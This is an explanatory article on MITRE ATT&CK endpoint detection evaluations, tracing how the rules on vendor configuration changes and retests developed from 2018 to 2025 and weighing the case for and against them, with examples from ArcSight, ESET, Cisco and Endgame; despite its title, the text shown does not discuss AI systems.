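# Vendor configuration changes during endpoint detection evaluations, and lessons for AI intrusion trials

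## How an endpoint detection evaluation works and when the product can be changed

Endpoint detection and response (EDR) is software that records activity on computers, raises alerts on suspicious behavior and can help stop it. An EDR product installs a small program, the sensor, on each laptop and server. The sensor logs which programs start and with what commands, which files they open and which machines they contact. It sends the log to a central console, where rules and statistical models search it for signs of an intruder. Older antivirus software mostly looked for known malicious files. That approach misses a lot of malicious activity, because an intruder already inside a network can do much of the work with built-in Windows tools that administrators also use every day.

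MITRE, a US nonprofit research organization, has run public tests of these products since 2018. It bases the tests on ATT&CK, its catalogue of attacker behavior, which is organized into tactics (the attacker's aims, such as getting hold of passwords) and techniques (the means, such as copying passwords out of a computer's memory). In each round MITRE imitates one or more real groups. In 2018 it imitated APT3, which researchers attribute to China's Ministry of State Security. In 2025 it tested products from eleven vendors against imitations of Scattered Spider, a criminal group, and Mustang Panda, a Chinese espionage group (MITRE, 2025).

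Frank Duff, who directed the evaluations at the time, told Vamosi (2021), in the security podcast *The Hacker Mind*, that every participating vendor paid the same single fee, which covered running the test and processing and releasing the results. MITRE Engenuity, the MITRE subsidiary that then ran the program, promised not to give scores, rankings or ratings. Its *Articulate Your Capabilities with ATT&CK Evaluations* describes the test as "a collaborative experience" that should give buyers usable facts and push vendors to improve. Once a vendor has seen what its product missed, it may change the product and have MITRE run parts of the attack again. This would look odd in most product tests, but the aim of improving products largely explains it.

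### Before the first attack step

MITRE Engenuity's *Methodology Overview* splits an evaluation into design, execution and release. In the design phase, MITRE picks a group, reads the public reports on it and writes a plan of attack. Duff told Vamosi that his team reproduced the group's behavior with similar tools, without trying to match the originals one for one, and produced a script that its operators copied and pasted during the run. The smallest unit of the script for which MITRE records a result is the substep, often a single command. According to Trend Micro's *The Storybook Approach to MITRE ATT&CK*, the 2020 round had 174 substeps and imitated the Carbanak group on the first day and FIN7 on the second. Trifiletti explains in *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations* that MITRE's own detection engineers also go through the attack's traces to work out what a product should be able to detect and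 from which data.

At this stage, the vendor already knows which group MITRE will imitate. MITRE (2020) named Carbanak and FIN7 as the next groups, and invited vendors to apply, in the same press release that announced the results of its second round, on the Russian group APT29. MITRE has also asked participants for their own research on the chosen group. Kaspersky, which took part in the APT29 round, confirms in *ATT&CK Evaluation Insights* that it sent some in. It thinks knowing the name gives no serious advantage, since an attacker can carry out the same technique in many ways. For a more recent round, Lex Crumpton of MITRE described a document that sets out techniques and scope, and said that vendors do not know which techniques MITRE will pick from it.

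So the vendor knows which adversaries will be emulated and roughly which techniques they use, but not the exact steps of the test. It can prepare by reading the same public reports as MITRE and writing detection rules for what it finds in them. If it ships those rules to customers before the test, they are part of the product.

Next the vendor gets access to the cyber range, an isolated network built for attack and defense tests. MITRE's ranges have been small. For the APT3 evaluation, AttackIQ's *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations of Cyber Security Products* lists one domain controller (the server that manages accounts and logins), a file server and three test machines, all in Microsoft's Azure cloud. The vendor installs its product and configures it as it likes. Duff conceded that this makes the results "a little apples to oranges", because some vendors turn the sensitivity far up while others stay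 close to the default settings.

The outcome is the starting configuration, which consists of the product version, settings and rules in place before the first attack step. MITRE publishes this configuration for each product. A good short example is *CrowdStrike Configuration*, from the APT3 round. CrowdStrike gave the exact version number of its Falcon product and reported that it had enabled every sensor visibility option, set cloud anti-malware detection to "Aggressive", the fourth of five levels, and left all prevention off. According to Kaspersky, the purpose of publishing these details is to let customers apply the same settings and reproduce the result.

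During the detection test, vendors disable blocking or switch it to an alert-only mode. If a product blocked the attack at the first step, MITRE would learn nothing about how well the product detects the hundred steps that follow.

From the 2020 round on, a vendor also had to declare before the start if it wanted to leave some machines, typically the Linux ones, without a sensor. The flag in the results applies only to changes made after testing has begun, so none of a vendor's earlier choices is flagged.

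### The run, the retest and the protection test

MITRE then runs its script. Vendor staff sit with the MITRE team, in a room or on a call, and Duff summarized the exchange to Vamosi as "this is what we did. Show us what you got". The vendor's staff then use their console to show any alerts and data they have for that substep. If they point to the wrong thing, MITRE may tell them so and say what it is looking for, such as use of a particular operating system API, and they look again. Security people call this purple teaming because it combines the attacking "red" team with the defending "blue" team. Duff said MITRE was "completely open book" about what it did, where and how.

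By the end of the last scenario, the vendor has learned every substep of the attack and where its product showed too little. At this point the rules allow a configuration change, meaning an alteration to the product after testing has begun.

In the APT29 round, a vendor whose product had missed something could get permission for extra tuning on the third day, according to Kaspersky. By 2024, the schedule included an optional fourth day on which vendors could redo steps in the hope of a better result, according to *MITRE ATT&CK 2024* (2024) by Palo Alto Networks, another participant. *Don't Trust Vendor Claims About Getting 100% On The MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, by the research firm Forrester, gives the same order of events for that round and says that vendors might add detection rules, add telemetry or change the user interface that day. A retest is a second run of an attack step after such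 a change.

In the 2023 round, which imitated the Turla group, the product of the Slovak security company ESET recorded some substeps without flagging them to the analyst. According to ESET's *Taking down Turla* (2023), the company wrote new detections for these substeps, the detections fired in the retest, and MITRE tagged the results as configuration changes. ESET added that it would have to see whether the new rules were useful on real-world data before deciding whether to put them in a future version. Some of the detections that MITRE published therefore came from rules that no customer had, and that customers might never get unless they wrote similar ones themselves.

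After the detection days, the vendor switches blocking on and MITRE tests whether the product stops the attack. MITRE first offered this protection test in the 2020 round, as an option. Jiang, a researcher at the participating vendor CyCraft, reports in *Understanding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Carbanank FIN7 Evaluation Results* that MITRE cut the attack into ten shorter test cases for that round. The test cases came from the same 20-step attack that MITRE had used for detection, so vendors already knew it. In 2024 MITRE wrote a separate plan for protection, which removes at least that advantage.

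MITRE then sorts the evidence into categories, takes feedback from the vendors and publishes the results. According to TheSecMaster's *Frequently Asked Questions About MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations*, a practitioner's blog, vendors see preliminary results and can object to them, but MITRE is not obliged to change anything. At this stage a vendor can dispute how MITRE has classified a detection but can no longer produce a new one. The published pages show each substep with its category and screenshots of the product, and MITRE Engenuity (2022) directs readers to a separate page for the vendor's configuration and to a data file with the full results.

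### The configuration-change flag

MITRE gives each substep a main category. "None" means the product offered no relevant data, and "Telemetry" means it recorded the event without marking it as malicious. "General", "Tactic" and "Technique" are the analytic detections. General marks the event as malicious, Tactic adds why an attacker would do it, and Technique adds how.

MITRE can add modifiers to the main category, and one of them is the configuration-change flag. The Chinese security company NSFOCUS has reproduced MITRE's definitions round by round. In the 2020 version, the flag applies when "the configuration of the capability was changed since the start of the evaluation", where "capability" means the product. MITRE says a vendor may make such a change to show that its product can collect or process additional data. The 2020 definitions divide the flag into three kinds.

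A "UX" (user experience) change affects only what the product displays. In MITRE's example, a product records the creation of new user accounts in its back end but does not show these records to the customer by default. When the vendor changes a back-end setting to show the record, MITRE categorizes the detection as Telemetry, with the flag "Configuration Change-UX". Nobody needs to repeat the attack, because the product had already recorded the data.

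"Detection Logic" covers changes to how the product processes its data. The vendor might write a new rule, enable an existing one or adjust a sensitivity setting so that the product raises a detection when MITRE runs the step again. ESET's new detections are of this kind. The label applies both to changing a setting that any customer could change and to writing a rule the day after MITRE has explained the attack, so readers can't determine from the label alone which of these happened.

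In a "Data Sources" change, the vendor makes the sensor collect new data. In MITRE's example, the vendor reconfigures the sensor to monitor file activity so that the product can register an intruder collecting documents. The sensor did not record this activity during the first run, and changing a rule or display setting cannot recover the missing data, so only a retest can show whether the change works. According to Jiang, the vendor usually believes that its product should have caught the step, then finds that the function it needed was not fully enabled.

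MITRE attaches the flag to individual detections. If a vendor changes one rule and two detections depend on it, only those two get the flag. A flag doesn't always mean that the product had missed the substep entirely. In an example from the 2019 definitions, a product records a series of commands as plain telemetry. The vendor then toggles a setting that adds the label "Discovery" (the tactic of exploring a network), and the result rises to Tactic, with a flag. To measure the effect of a change, one has to compare the flagged detection with what the product showed before.

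MITRE did not extend the flag to the 2020 protection test. The only modifier in that test, "User Consent", marks a block made after a user approved it.

Like the configuration change flag, the "Delayed" flag marks a detection that was absent when the attacker acted, but it concerns only timing. MITRE applies it when something slows the detection's arrival, such as a machine-learning model that needs extra processing and detects stolen credentials only after the normal interval for incoming data. Routine processing time and connection problems in the range do not count. In the first two rounds, which let vendors' human analysts take part, a late message from an analyst also counted as delayed. A delayed detection can come from a product whose configuration has not changed since the start, so a customer with the same settings could expect the same late alert. If the detection followed a configuration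 change, the customer would have to make the same change first. MITRE can attach both flags to one detection.

### A flagged result from 2018

Both flags appear in one entry from the APT3 round. According to MITRE's *APT3 Evaluation*, in the first of that round's two scenarios MITRE controlled the compromised machines with Cobalt Strike, a commercial attack tool. In substep 2.H.1, the operator used it to run "reg query", a standard Windows command, on a registry entry that held system policy settings. The registry is the database where Windows keeps its settings. An intruder reads this entry to learn how the administrators have locked down the machine. Recording the command is easy, but deciding that it is suspicious takes some context, because an administrator might read the same entry for routine reasons.

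The blog Reply-To-All has set out the results of twelve products for this substep side by side. Only one of them, from the vendor Endgame, has a configuration-change flag. Its entry consists of two detections:

| What the product showed | MITRE's label |
|---|---|
| The command and its arguments, linked to an earlier alert on a malicious file | Telemetry-Tainted |
| An alert named "Enumeration Command Sequences", linked to the same earlier alert | General Behavior-Configuration Change-Delayed-Tainted |

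In 2018, "Tainted" meant a detection that the product had linked to something it had already flagged as malicious. "General Behavior" meant an alert on suspicious activity that did not identify the specific technique. Endgame's alert fired when a certain number of exploratory commands ran within a set time, which is a sensible way to handle commands that look harmless individually.

The telemetry has no configuration-change flag, so it belongs to the first-run result, which is what the product detected under its starting configuration. The alert has the flag, so it is not part of that result. With its original settings, Endgame's product recorded the command and connected it to a malicious file, and an analyst who followed that connection would have found the command. The product raised no alert on the exploration itself until the vendor had made a change. The flag does not show what kind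 of change this was, because MITRE had not yet divided the flag into kinds. It also does not show whether MITRE ran the command a second time, since the 2018 definition covered both rules that a vendor applied retroactively to stored data and rules that it tried out in a retest.

CrowdStrike's entry for the same command also combines tainted telemetry with a General Behavior detection, which was delayed. The detection was an email from OverWatch, CrowdStrike's team of human threat hunters, identifying the registry query as reconnaissance. CrowdStrike had declared OverWatch as part of its starting configuration, so there was no change to flag, and the email counts toward the first-run result even though it came late.

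## How the rules on configuration changes developed from 2018 onward

The record from 2018 to 2025 only partly supports the common view that MITRE has tightened the rules on configuration changes. MITRE stopped counting the work of vendors' human analysts, changed how it counts and displays results, and wrote a separate attack for the protection test. But in 2025 vendors could still change their products after the first run, and there is no evidence that MITRE banned this in any round.

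The table lists the main changes by the first round for which there is evidence of them.

| Round | What changed | Kind of rule |
|---|---|---|
| APT29 (2019) | Vendors may do extra tuning on the third day, with permission | Time limit |
| Carbanak and FIN7 (2020) | Findings by vendors' human analysts no longer count | Ban on analysts' help; configuration changes stay |
| Carbanak and FIN7 (2020) | The flag names the kind of change | Disclosure |
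| Wizard Spider and Sandworm (2022) | MITRE records only the most detailed detection for each substep | Counting |
| Turla (2023) | MITRE redesigns its results pages | Display |
| Ransomware and North Korean malware (2024) | The protection test uses an attack that vendors have not seen | Test design |

MITRE Engenuity describes its general process in one overview and publishes the rules for each round on separate pages. Much of the detail on schedules and retests comes from participating vendors, which have products to sell.

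### 2018 and 2019: changes alongside human analysts

The flag for configuration changes existed from the start. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) reports that the APT3 round had 136 substeps and twelve participants. As Endgame's entry showed, the flag did not yet indicate whether MITRE had rerun a step. Under the definitions that NSFOCUS reproduces, the most specific kind of alert needed a visible mark, such as an icon or an impact score, so a vendor could in principle improve a result just by changing what the console displayed. It is unclear on which day of the test vendors made their changes.

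The timing of configuration changes is better known for the APT29 round, because Kaspersky described a third day on which vendors could get permission for extra tuning. This is the earliest time limit on record, and it was generous, since vendors had already seen the attack by then. Most of the 21 participants made configuration changes or relied on delayed detections. Kaplinska (2020), in *A deeper dive into the APT29 MITRE ATT&CK evaluation*, wrote that her employer, Microsoft, was one of only three vendors that did neither.

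In that round MITRE also gave credit for what people found. As the Swedish site IT-Finans explains, the MSSP ("managed security service provider") category showed that a vendor had used analysts as well as its product to detect an attack or gather data about it. Two modifiers also depended on human work. "Host Interrogation" marked data that someone had pulled from a machine by hand, and "Residual Artifact" marked evidence that someone had to extract from what the attacker left behind, such as a malware file.

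Readers could subtract the flagged results, and Trend Micro gave its own score for the round both with and without configuration changes. The analysts' contribution was harder to subtract. Trend Micro complained that removing the MSSP detections lowered a vendor's score too much, because the calculation in effect counted the analysts' contribution twice.

### 2020: MITRE removes the analysts and keeps the retests

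In the Carbanak and FIN7 round, MITRE removed the MSSP category and both of these modifiers, according to Jiang, whose company took part in 2019 and 2020. It also dropped the "Alert", "Correlated" and "Innovative" modifiers, which it could not apply evenly across vendors. Jiang thought "Innovative" was well meant but far too subjective.

Jiang says the MSSP category ended because it had caused too much controversy. The analysts already knew which group MITRE was imitating and what that group had done, which real defenders rarely know, and someone with that knowledge can find meaning in almost any data. This is a participant's interpretation, and MITRE may have had a different reason.

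Jiang's objection also applies to retests. An engineer who writes a detection rule the day after MITRE has explained the attack has the same hindsight as an analyst who searches the data for it. MITRE stopped crediting the analyst's work but continued to credit the engineer's, with a flag. One possible justification is that a rule keeps working without the engineer and a vendor can ship it to every customer, but I have not seen MITRE make this argument.

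eSecurity Planet's *MITRE Expands Security Testing to Services, Deception Tools & More* describes MITRE's call for participants in a separate evaluation of managed services, in which the vendor's analysts watch the customer's network. Participants would not learn which group MITRE was imitating until the testing was over, and they could not block or repair anything. MITRE would then go through the whole attack with them. This design addresses the hindsight problem directly, since the analysts finish their work before anyone tells them what happened.

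Retests continued in the main evaluation. The best evidence for 2020 comes from ArcSight, a product that collects and analyzes logs from many sources. OpenText's *MITRE ATTACK Evaluations Round 3* is a page where customers could download the two sets of rules that ArcSight used in October 2020. ArcSight ran the first set, labeled "no-optimization", on the first two days. On the third day it ran the second set, with "minor config modifications" that caught many things the first had missed. OpenText labels the second set "recommended" but warns that it produces more false positives (alerts triggered by harmless activity).

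The ArcSight files also show that the 2019 and 2020 rounds both had a third day for changes. Descriptions of a retest day in later rounds are therefore weak evidence that those rounds introduced a new restriction.

By 2020 the flag for configuration changes had three kinds, for changes to the display, the detection logic and the data sources. This disclosure rule gave readers more information about a change but did not stop a vendor from making one.

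But in 2020 MITRE also began presenting results in a way that made configuration changes easier to overlook. Jiang reports that each vendor's overview page now opened with four numbers: the count of all detections, the substeps with an analytic detection, the substeps with telemetry, and the substeps with either. He found this odd for an organization that had promised not to give scores. Shen and colleagues point out that the modifiers don't affect these numbers, so a product that detected every substep only after a configuration change would get the same figures as one that detected them all under its starting configuration. The results for individual substeps still showed the modifiers.

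### 2022 and 2023: new ways to count and show results

In its 2022 evaluation, MITRE imitated Wizard Spider, a criminal group known for ransomware, and Sandworm, a Russian state group. MITRE still flagged configuration changes, and Shen and colleagues treat the flag as a negative mark on a detection. They do not give the schedule, so it is unclear whether MITRE reserved a separate day for retests.

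In 2022, MITRE began recording only the detection with the most context for each substep, where previously it could list several. The totals fell accordingly. The figures in Shen and colleagues' paper work out to about 1.5 detections per vendor and substep in the 2020 round (7,350 detections, 29 vendors, 174 substeps) and about 0.95 in the 2022 round (3,098 detections, 30 vendors, 109 substeps).

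Under the 2022 method, a single entry could omit what a product had recorded before a configuration change. Endgame's 2018 result for the registry query included both telemetry from the first run and an alert flagged as depending on a configuration change. The 2022 method would have kept only the alert. A reader of that entry would have known that the alert depended on a change, but not whether the product had recorded the command or missed it on the first run. Shen and colleagues do not discuss this loss of detail, and MITRE may have kept first-run results elsewhere in its data. The paper also does not give MITRE's reason for the new method, though the method did simplify the numbers, because the substeps with telemetry and those with analytic detections now added up to the total the product had seen.

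ESET's new detections are good evidence of retests in the 2023 Turla round, but it is unclear when the retests took place. Slides from Palo Alto Networks (2024) list only three days for that round: one for each of the two detection scenarios and one for the protection test. The slides may omit an optional day. Otherwise, the retests must have been fitted in around the scheduled runs.

Accounts also differ on how much of the attack MITRE repeated. Cyber Defense Magazine writes that vendors could change their systems and "retest the entire attack sequence". ESET describes a rerun in connection with particular substeps, and Palo Alto Networks, writing about 2024, describes vendors redoing steps. The difference matters because a full rerun could reveal that a new rule had broken a detection elsewhere, while a rerun of one substep could not.

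By 2023, comparing a product's results before and after configuration changes had become easier. WithSecure, a Finnish vendor that took part, wrote that MITRE highlighted configuration changes in the results, and that one competitor had improved significantly between "the initial test and the final test". WithSecure made one change itself, which it said was also needed outside the evaluation. Another participant, Cynet, advised buyers to use the results from before any changes, because defenders cannot reconfigure a product after it misses a real attack and then try again.

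Sophos' *Results from the 2023 MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Evaluations* reports that MITRE "completely overhauled" its results pages that year, making it easier to see the detection category for each substep. Sophos does not say whether the new pages also made it easier to leave out flagged results. The overhaul did not require vendors to be clearer in their own announcements, and Sophos reported that its product had detected 141 of 143 substeps without saying whether this included detections that followed a configuration change.

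WithSecure also says that MITRE expected vendors to bring the same "off the shelf" product that they sold to customers, which looks like a much stricter rule. The expectation seems to have covered only the product that a vendor brought to the test, and vendors still had wide freedom over its settings. ESET's retest in the same round shows that the expectation did not apply throughout the test, which would have ruled out most retests.

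### 2024: a day for changes, then an unseen attack

The 2024 round has the clearest schedule. According to CyberScoop's *Latest round of MITRE ATT&CK evaluations put cybersecurity products through rigors of ransomware*, it began with the detection test on products from 19 vendors, continued with the day for changes and retests, and ended with the protection test.

CyberScoop also reports that MITRE used the day to see whether vendors could improve detection and protection by making targeted changes. The article draws on an interview with William Booth, the general manager of the evaluations, but the explanation is in the reporter's words. It fits what MITRE had said about the program since its early rounds. When MITRE published the APT29 results, it quoted Frank Duff on "working with vendors who want to improve their products". So the stated purpose of retests seems to have stayed much the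 same while the rest of the evaluation changed.

The configuration change flag also kept its basic meaning. According to Palo Alto Networks, in 2024 it marked a product that the vendor had changed "while the evaluation was still in progress", which is close to the 2020 definition. The delay flag seems to have changed more. In 2020 it covered slow automatic processing. In 2024, as Palo Alto Networks paraphrases it, the flag meant that the product had generated an event by itself but a person had to add something before the event met MITRE's criteria. If this paraphrase is accurate, the results again showed some human help, four years after MITRE had removed the categories for it.

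The most important change in 2024 was to the protection test. In 2023, according to ESET, MITRE still made its 13 protection tests by dividing up the 143 substeps of the detection attack. The 2024 protection test had a separate plan, which was a held-out attack, meaning an attack variant that whoever configures the defense does not see until the scored run.

MITRE could allow changes before the protection test and still get this benefit. According to CyberScoop, it deliberately scheduled the day for changes between the two tests to see how well vendors could adapt. A narrow rule that a vendor had added for one command in the detection test would do little against a different attack, but a change that improved the product more generally could still help. It is unclear whether vendors in 2024 or any earlier round had to restore their starting configuration before the protection test.

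The detection tests had no similar change. After the day set aside for configuration changes, MITRE repeated steps that vendors had already seen, so a detection in the retest showed that the new rule worked on the attack the vendor wrote it for. In 2024, MITRE did make careless changes riskier by adding harmless background activity to the test. In its call for participants, MITRE Engenuity presented this addition as part of a focus on efficiency, along with new metrics and several smaller emulations.

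### 2025 and the plans for 2026

Retests continued in 2025. ESET writes that participants "could tinker with their product following their first run" in the detection test. It explains that security teams constantly reconfigure their systems as threats change, and that the test is supposed to reflect this. This argument differs somewhat from the one about improving products, because it treats the ease of changing a product as worth testing. ESET accordingly advises buyers to look at how well a product performs after reconfiguration.

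Trend Micro's *Trend Vision One™ Stacks Up Against Scattered Spider and Mustang Panda* labels its main results "after configuration change", including 100% analytic coverage across all major attack steps. Trend Micro does not give the matching first-run result, so a buyer who reads only the announcement cannot tell how much the changes contributed.

The same list includes 100% protection, but it is unclear from ESET's and Trend Micro's accounts whether vendors could carry their changes into the protection test. ESET mentions the configuration change as a difference between the detection test and the protection test. That could mean that vendors made no changes during the protection test, or that they had to restore their original settings before it. Trend Micro's heading could mean that its changed product went on to the protection test, or it could just be a loose title for a list of good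 results.

MITRE described its 2025 changes differently, saying it had put more emphasis on protection and rebalanced the detection test toward reliable alerts that give security teams useful context. This made the test harder for products that raise too many alerts, whether or not the vendor had changed their configuration during the test.

Readers could still look for the flag that marks a configuration change. Exabeam's guide *Decoding the 2025 MITRE ATT&CK Evals* (January 2026) tells analysts to check for these changes and warns that frequent ones suggest a "MITRE Mode" tuned for the lab. Exabeam also found that the raw data file was not accessible at the time. Without it, anyone removing the flagged detections from eleven vendors' results has to go through the published pages substep by substep.

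Trifiletti lists MITRE's principles for 2026 as collaboration with the community, "transparency, consistency, and rigor", and continuous evolution. She invites vendors and practitioners to help shape the exercise's design, objectives and metrics, but does not say whether retests will continue. The advisory council that MITRE (2026) announced in April is meant to guide the ATT&CK catalogue, not the evaluations.

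Field Effect (2026), a company that monitors customers' networks for attacks, made its own promise in May to take part without "scenario-specific adjustments". It did not say whether this meant preparation before the test, changes during it, or both.

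## The case for letting vendors change settings and retest

The case for retests is easiest to understand from the evaluations' origin in exercises where MITRE's red teams attacked MITRE's own defenders. Frank Duff, one of the defenders, told Vamosi that the attacks came every other month. ATT&CK began as a spreadsheet that let both sides describe the same behavior in the same words. The team also used it to track progress. After each exercise the defenders picked some gaps to work on, and the next exercise showed their managers how much they had improved.

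It would be silly to leave a known gap open in an exercise like this just to keep the results comparable. A retest shortens the cycle from two months to a few days.

MITRE staff still describe the evaluations in these terms. In an interview excerpted by MITRE, Lex Crumpton called them "more of an adversary-emulation, purple-teaming, collaboration effort". Trifiletti writes that "the goal isn't just assessment" but also helping vendors, defenders and researchers learn together. MITRE Engenuity's *ATT&CK Evaluations* says the evaluations also aim to improve the whole market by exposing gaps.

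Part of the argument is that MITRE does not rank the products. In a ranking, letting vendors that did poorly retest would be unfair to the others, but if MITRE only describes how each product handles an attack, one vendor's second attempt does not disadvantage another, at least in theory.

These arguments support the evaluation as a whole. The argument for retests has to be pieced together from MITRE's definitions and what participants have written.

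### Finding out why a product missed something

Suppose an intruder creates a new user account and the vendor's staff find nothing about it in their console. There are at least three possible reasons. The sensor may never have collected the event, the product may have collected it without having a rule that marks it as suspicious, or the record may exist in a back-end database that the console doesn't display. (With a missing rule, the staff would normally still find the raw record, and MITRE would categorize the result as Telemetry.)

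Readers of the published results can't tell whether a record was missing or hidden. In the first two rounds, MITRE could attach notes and screenshots to a "None", for example to describe related data that did not quite meet the standard. Under the 2020 definitions, which NSFOCUS reproduced, a "None" came with no notes or screenshots.

Configuration changes can show why a product failed to report an action. The vendor first changes the display. If a record of the new account appears, the product had already collected it. If the record was already visible but raised no alert, the vendor enables or writes a rule, and MITRE creates another account to see whether the rule fires. If there is no record, the vendor has to make the sensor collect more and then ask for a retest. The method works best with one change at a time, because a vendor that changes the sensor and the rules together can't tell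 whether both changes were needed.

The cause matters to a customer who already owns the product. After a break-in, an investigator who knows where to look can still recover a hidden record, but not an event that the sensor never collected.

A missed detection can also be the installer's fault. Vendor staff set up the product in an unfamiliar network, and if they forget to turn on a setting, MITRE may publish the miss as a limit of the product. Even Cynet, which thinks retests make "no sense in real world scenarios", concedes that they let a team correct its configuration mistakes.

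MITRE's early definitions fit this purpose well. In 2018 and 2019, it described retests as a way "to show functionality that exists in the capability". That description fits a feature the vendor forgot to turn on better than a rule an engineer wrote the night before, although MITRE allowed both. By 2020, MITRE had dropped the phrase, and its example was a change that lets a rule "successfully trigger during a retest".

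Palo Alto Networks advises readers to use flagged detections "for informational purposes only" and not as a measure of a product's effectiveness. The company meant this as a warning, but it also fairly describes the purpose of a diagnostic test.

### Changes that customers can copy

Diagnosing a problem helps customers more if they can apply the fix themselves. In its 2018 definition, MITRE said the evidence for a flagged detection should include notes on why and how the vendor made the change, and how a user could request it. The last item was necessary because some settings are on the vendor's servers, where customers can't access them. The 2019 and 2020 definitions omit this requirement, though MITRE may have kept it in its working rules.

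*Using the ATT&CK Evaluations to Fill Defensive Gaps*, by the security consultancy Wolf & Company, shows how a customer might use the published material. Its example is CrowdStrike's entry in the 2022 evaluation of managed services. The downloadable archive contains emails, screenshots and reports from each day of testing, and readers can look up the vendor's configuration changes "so you can implement them yourself". MITRE also publishes the attack, including the programs and step-by-step instructions, so a customer can copy a change and then run the attack to test it.

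Customers don't necessarily need a red team for this. MITRE released a do-it-yourself version of the attack alongside the APT29 results. It ran on CALDERA, MITRE's automated attack software, and Duff recommended it to organizations that could not afford a red team. Cisco has promoted the same idea to its customers in a webcast hosted by SANS, a security training organization.

ArcSight's two sets of rules, one for the first two days of the evaluation and one for the third, are the best example of a vendor giving customers its changes. OpenText's page also lists the logs the rules need. A customer has to turn on command-line auditing in Windows, detailed logging of PowerShell scripts and twelve types of event in Sysmon, a free Microsoft monitoring tool. The customer also has to supply firewall, proxy, antivirus and Linux logs. The page includes a separate file for replaying events from the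 evaluation.

Copying these rules and settings takes some care. OpenText labels the rules as community content, so customers must use its community forums for help instead of its regular software support. ArcSight also set its suppression list to an unusual one minute instead of the default 24 hours, presumably so that repeated alerts would keep appearing. The page lists 482 downloads, which shows some interest but not how many customers used the rules.

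### What vendors say they improved

Several vendors report that the evaluations made their products better. In the press release on the APT29 round, F-Secure said it had improved its detection coverage and user experience. HanSight, a Chinese vendor, said more specifically that it had found blind spots, which helped it design better rules, and had learned how useful different Windows logs were for detecting threats. These two lessons roughly match the distinction between a missing rule and missing data. But both companies' statements are short testimonials that MITRE chose to publish, and neither company said which changes reached customers.

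Elias Levy, chief architect of Cisco's endpoint product, wrote on the Cisco blog after the 2020 round that evaluations help vendors find their gaps and plan new features. The product manager, Shyue Hong Chuang, later told SC Magazine that the product had become three times better at delivering analytic detections. He credited both better mapping of detections to ATT&CK and a decision to show customers behavioral telemetry. The article does not explain how Cisco measured the improvement.

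In the 2022 round, Cisco's product failed to stop an attacker with stolen credentials from installing malware on a Linux server and gaining lasting access to it. According to Chuang, the Linux product already had the necessary detections, some of them very reliable, but had no way to kill the malicious process. Changing settings during the test therefore could not have fixed the failure. Cisco planned to bring its behavioral protection to Linux in response (SC Magazine, 2022).

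The cases with enough detail to compare are these:

| Vendor | Change | When | What customers received |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcSight | Modified rules that caught steps missed earlier | During the 2020 round | The rules, as a download |
| Cisco | Better ATT&CK mapping and more visible telemetry | After the 2020 round | An improved product |
| Cisco | Automatic blocking of suspicious behavior on Linux | Planned after the 2022 round | A public commitment |
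| ESET | New detections for activity that the product had only recorded | During the 2023 round | No commitment to ship the detections |

Only the ArcSight and ESET changes depended on the chance to alter the product during the evaluation. Cisco needed to know what it had missed, which MITRE could have told it after the last attack without a retest. So the Cisco case is good evidence for telling vendors what they missed, but weak evidence for letting them retest.

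ESET also reported better Linux detection in 2023, when MITRE tested version 1.10 of ESET's product after testing 1.6 in the previous round. The newer version detected the attackers setting up a filter to capture network traffic. But ESET does not say that the earlier evaluation prompted the improvement. Duff said more broadly that products showed "improved capabilities" in each round, in MITRE Engenuity's announcement of the Carbanak and FIN7 results, reposted by CIO Influence. This is hard to check because MITRE imitates different groups each time and vendors get better at preparing.

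A vendor can also rerun the published attack in its own laboratory, but without an independent observer. When MITRE runs the retest, customers have some assurance that the change did what the vendor says it did, and the result is on the public record. This seems to me the best argument for having MITRE run the retest, and it depends on MITRE publishing the change in enough detail to copy.

### What each kind of change shows

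The argument works well for changes to the display. If a record from the first run appears as soon as the vendor changes a setting, the product did collect the data, and a result of "None" would have been misleading. The customer does have a problem, but it is easy to fix. Cisco seems to have made roughly this kind of fix permanently when it decided to show customers more telemetry.

Switching on an existing sensor function shows that the product can collect the data, but not whether a customer should want it to. By ESET's account, many of its misses in 2023 involved compressing, encoding or encrypting files, which ordinary users and programs do all the time. ESET argues that detecting this is generally useful only if the product also keeps track of what was compressed or encrypted, which takes much more storage and badly slows the system. It was more interested in detecting programs that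 pass executable files through named pipes, a Windows channel for moving data between processes. It expected this to produce few false positives and help analysts. A retest could have produced a detection in either case, and both detections would have carried the same flag.

The same goes for enabling a rule the vendor had left off or raising a sensitivity setting. The vendor had already built the detection and decided, perhaps for good reason, not to use it by default. A successful retest shows that the detection works, but its false alarm rate has to be measured separately.

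The case for retesting is weakest when a vendor writes a rule for a command that MITRE has just explained. If the rule fires, it shows that the sensor collected enough data and that the product lets someone write a suitable rule. Both are worth knowing, and ESET points out that its customers can write their own detections in the same way. But the rule may fail if an attacker does the same thing another way. In the APT3 round, for example, a rule that looked for the words "reg query" would miss an intruder who read the same registry entry with PowerShell.

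MITRE Engenuity explains that adversaries may carry out one technique "in very different ways", so it deliberately varies the method within an evaluation. Kaspersky goes further and calls it incorrect to say that a product covers a technique, since the product may recognize only some versions of it. Variation within the script is a good check on rules that a vendor wrote before the test, but a poor one on rules written afterwards, because by then the vendor has seen all the variants.

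Some new rules are broader than this. ESET's product detected one credential attack by the access rights that the tool Mimikatz requests when it opens another process, so renaming the tool would not evade detection. An engineer could write a rule like this during an evaluation, but evaluators would need a second, different attack to distinguish it from a rule that matches a single command.

### Buyers who treat the evaluation as an examination

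This argument assumes that people read the results as a diagnosis, but many vendors advertise them as exam grades. When Palo Alto Networks announced that it would sit out a later evaluation, it pointed out that its product had achieved 100% technique-level detections in the previous two "without delays or configuration changes". Kaplinska made a similar boast for Microsoft in 2020. A company is unlikely to advertise that it made no changes if it thinks buyers see changes as a normal part of a joint exercise.

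Vendors also have commercial reasons to take part. Cisco's Eric Howard told SC Magazine that the company's motives were "not altogether altruistic", and Chuang said participation "gets us a seat at the table". In the 2020 press release where Duff praised MITRE's collaborative approach, CyCraft's chief executive welcomed the evaluations as a "blue-team cyber colosseum" where vendors go "head-to-head".

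MITRE responds that it supplies facts and buyers must judge them. Duff accepted that customers were tired of hearing every vendor claim victory, but he did not blame the vendors, since MITRE works with them to help them do well. He argued that products have different strengths, so each vendor can truthfully claim its "own amount of win". A buyer who doubts a claim of 100% coverage can check the published results to see what it means.

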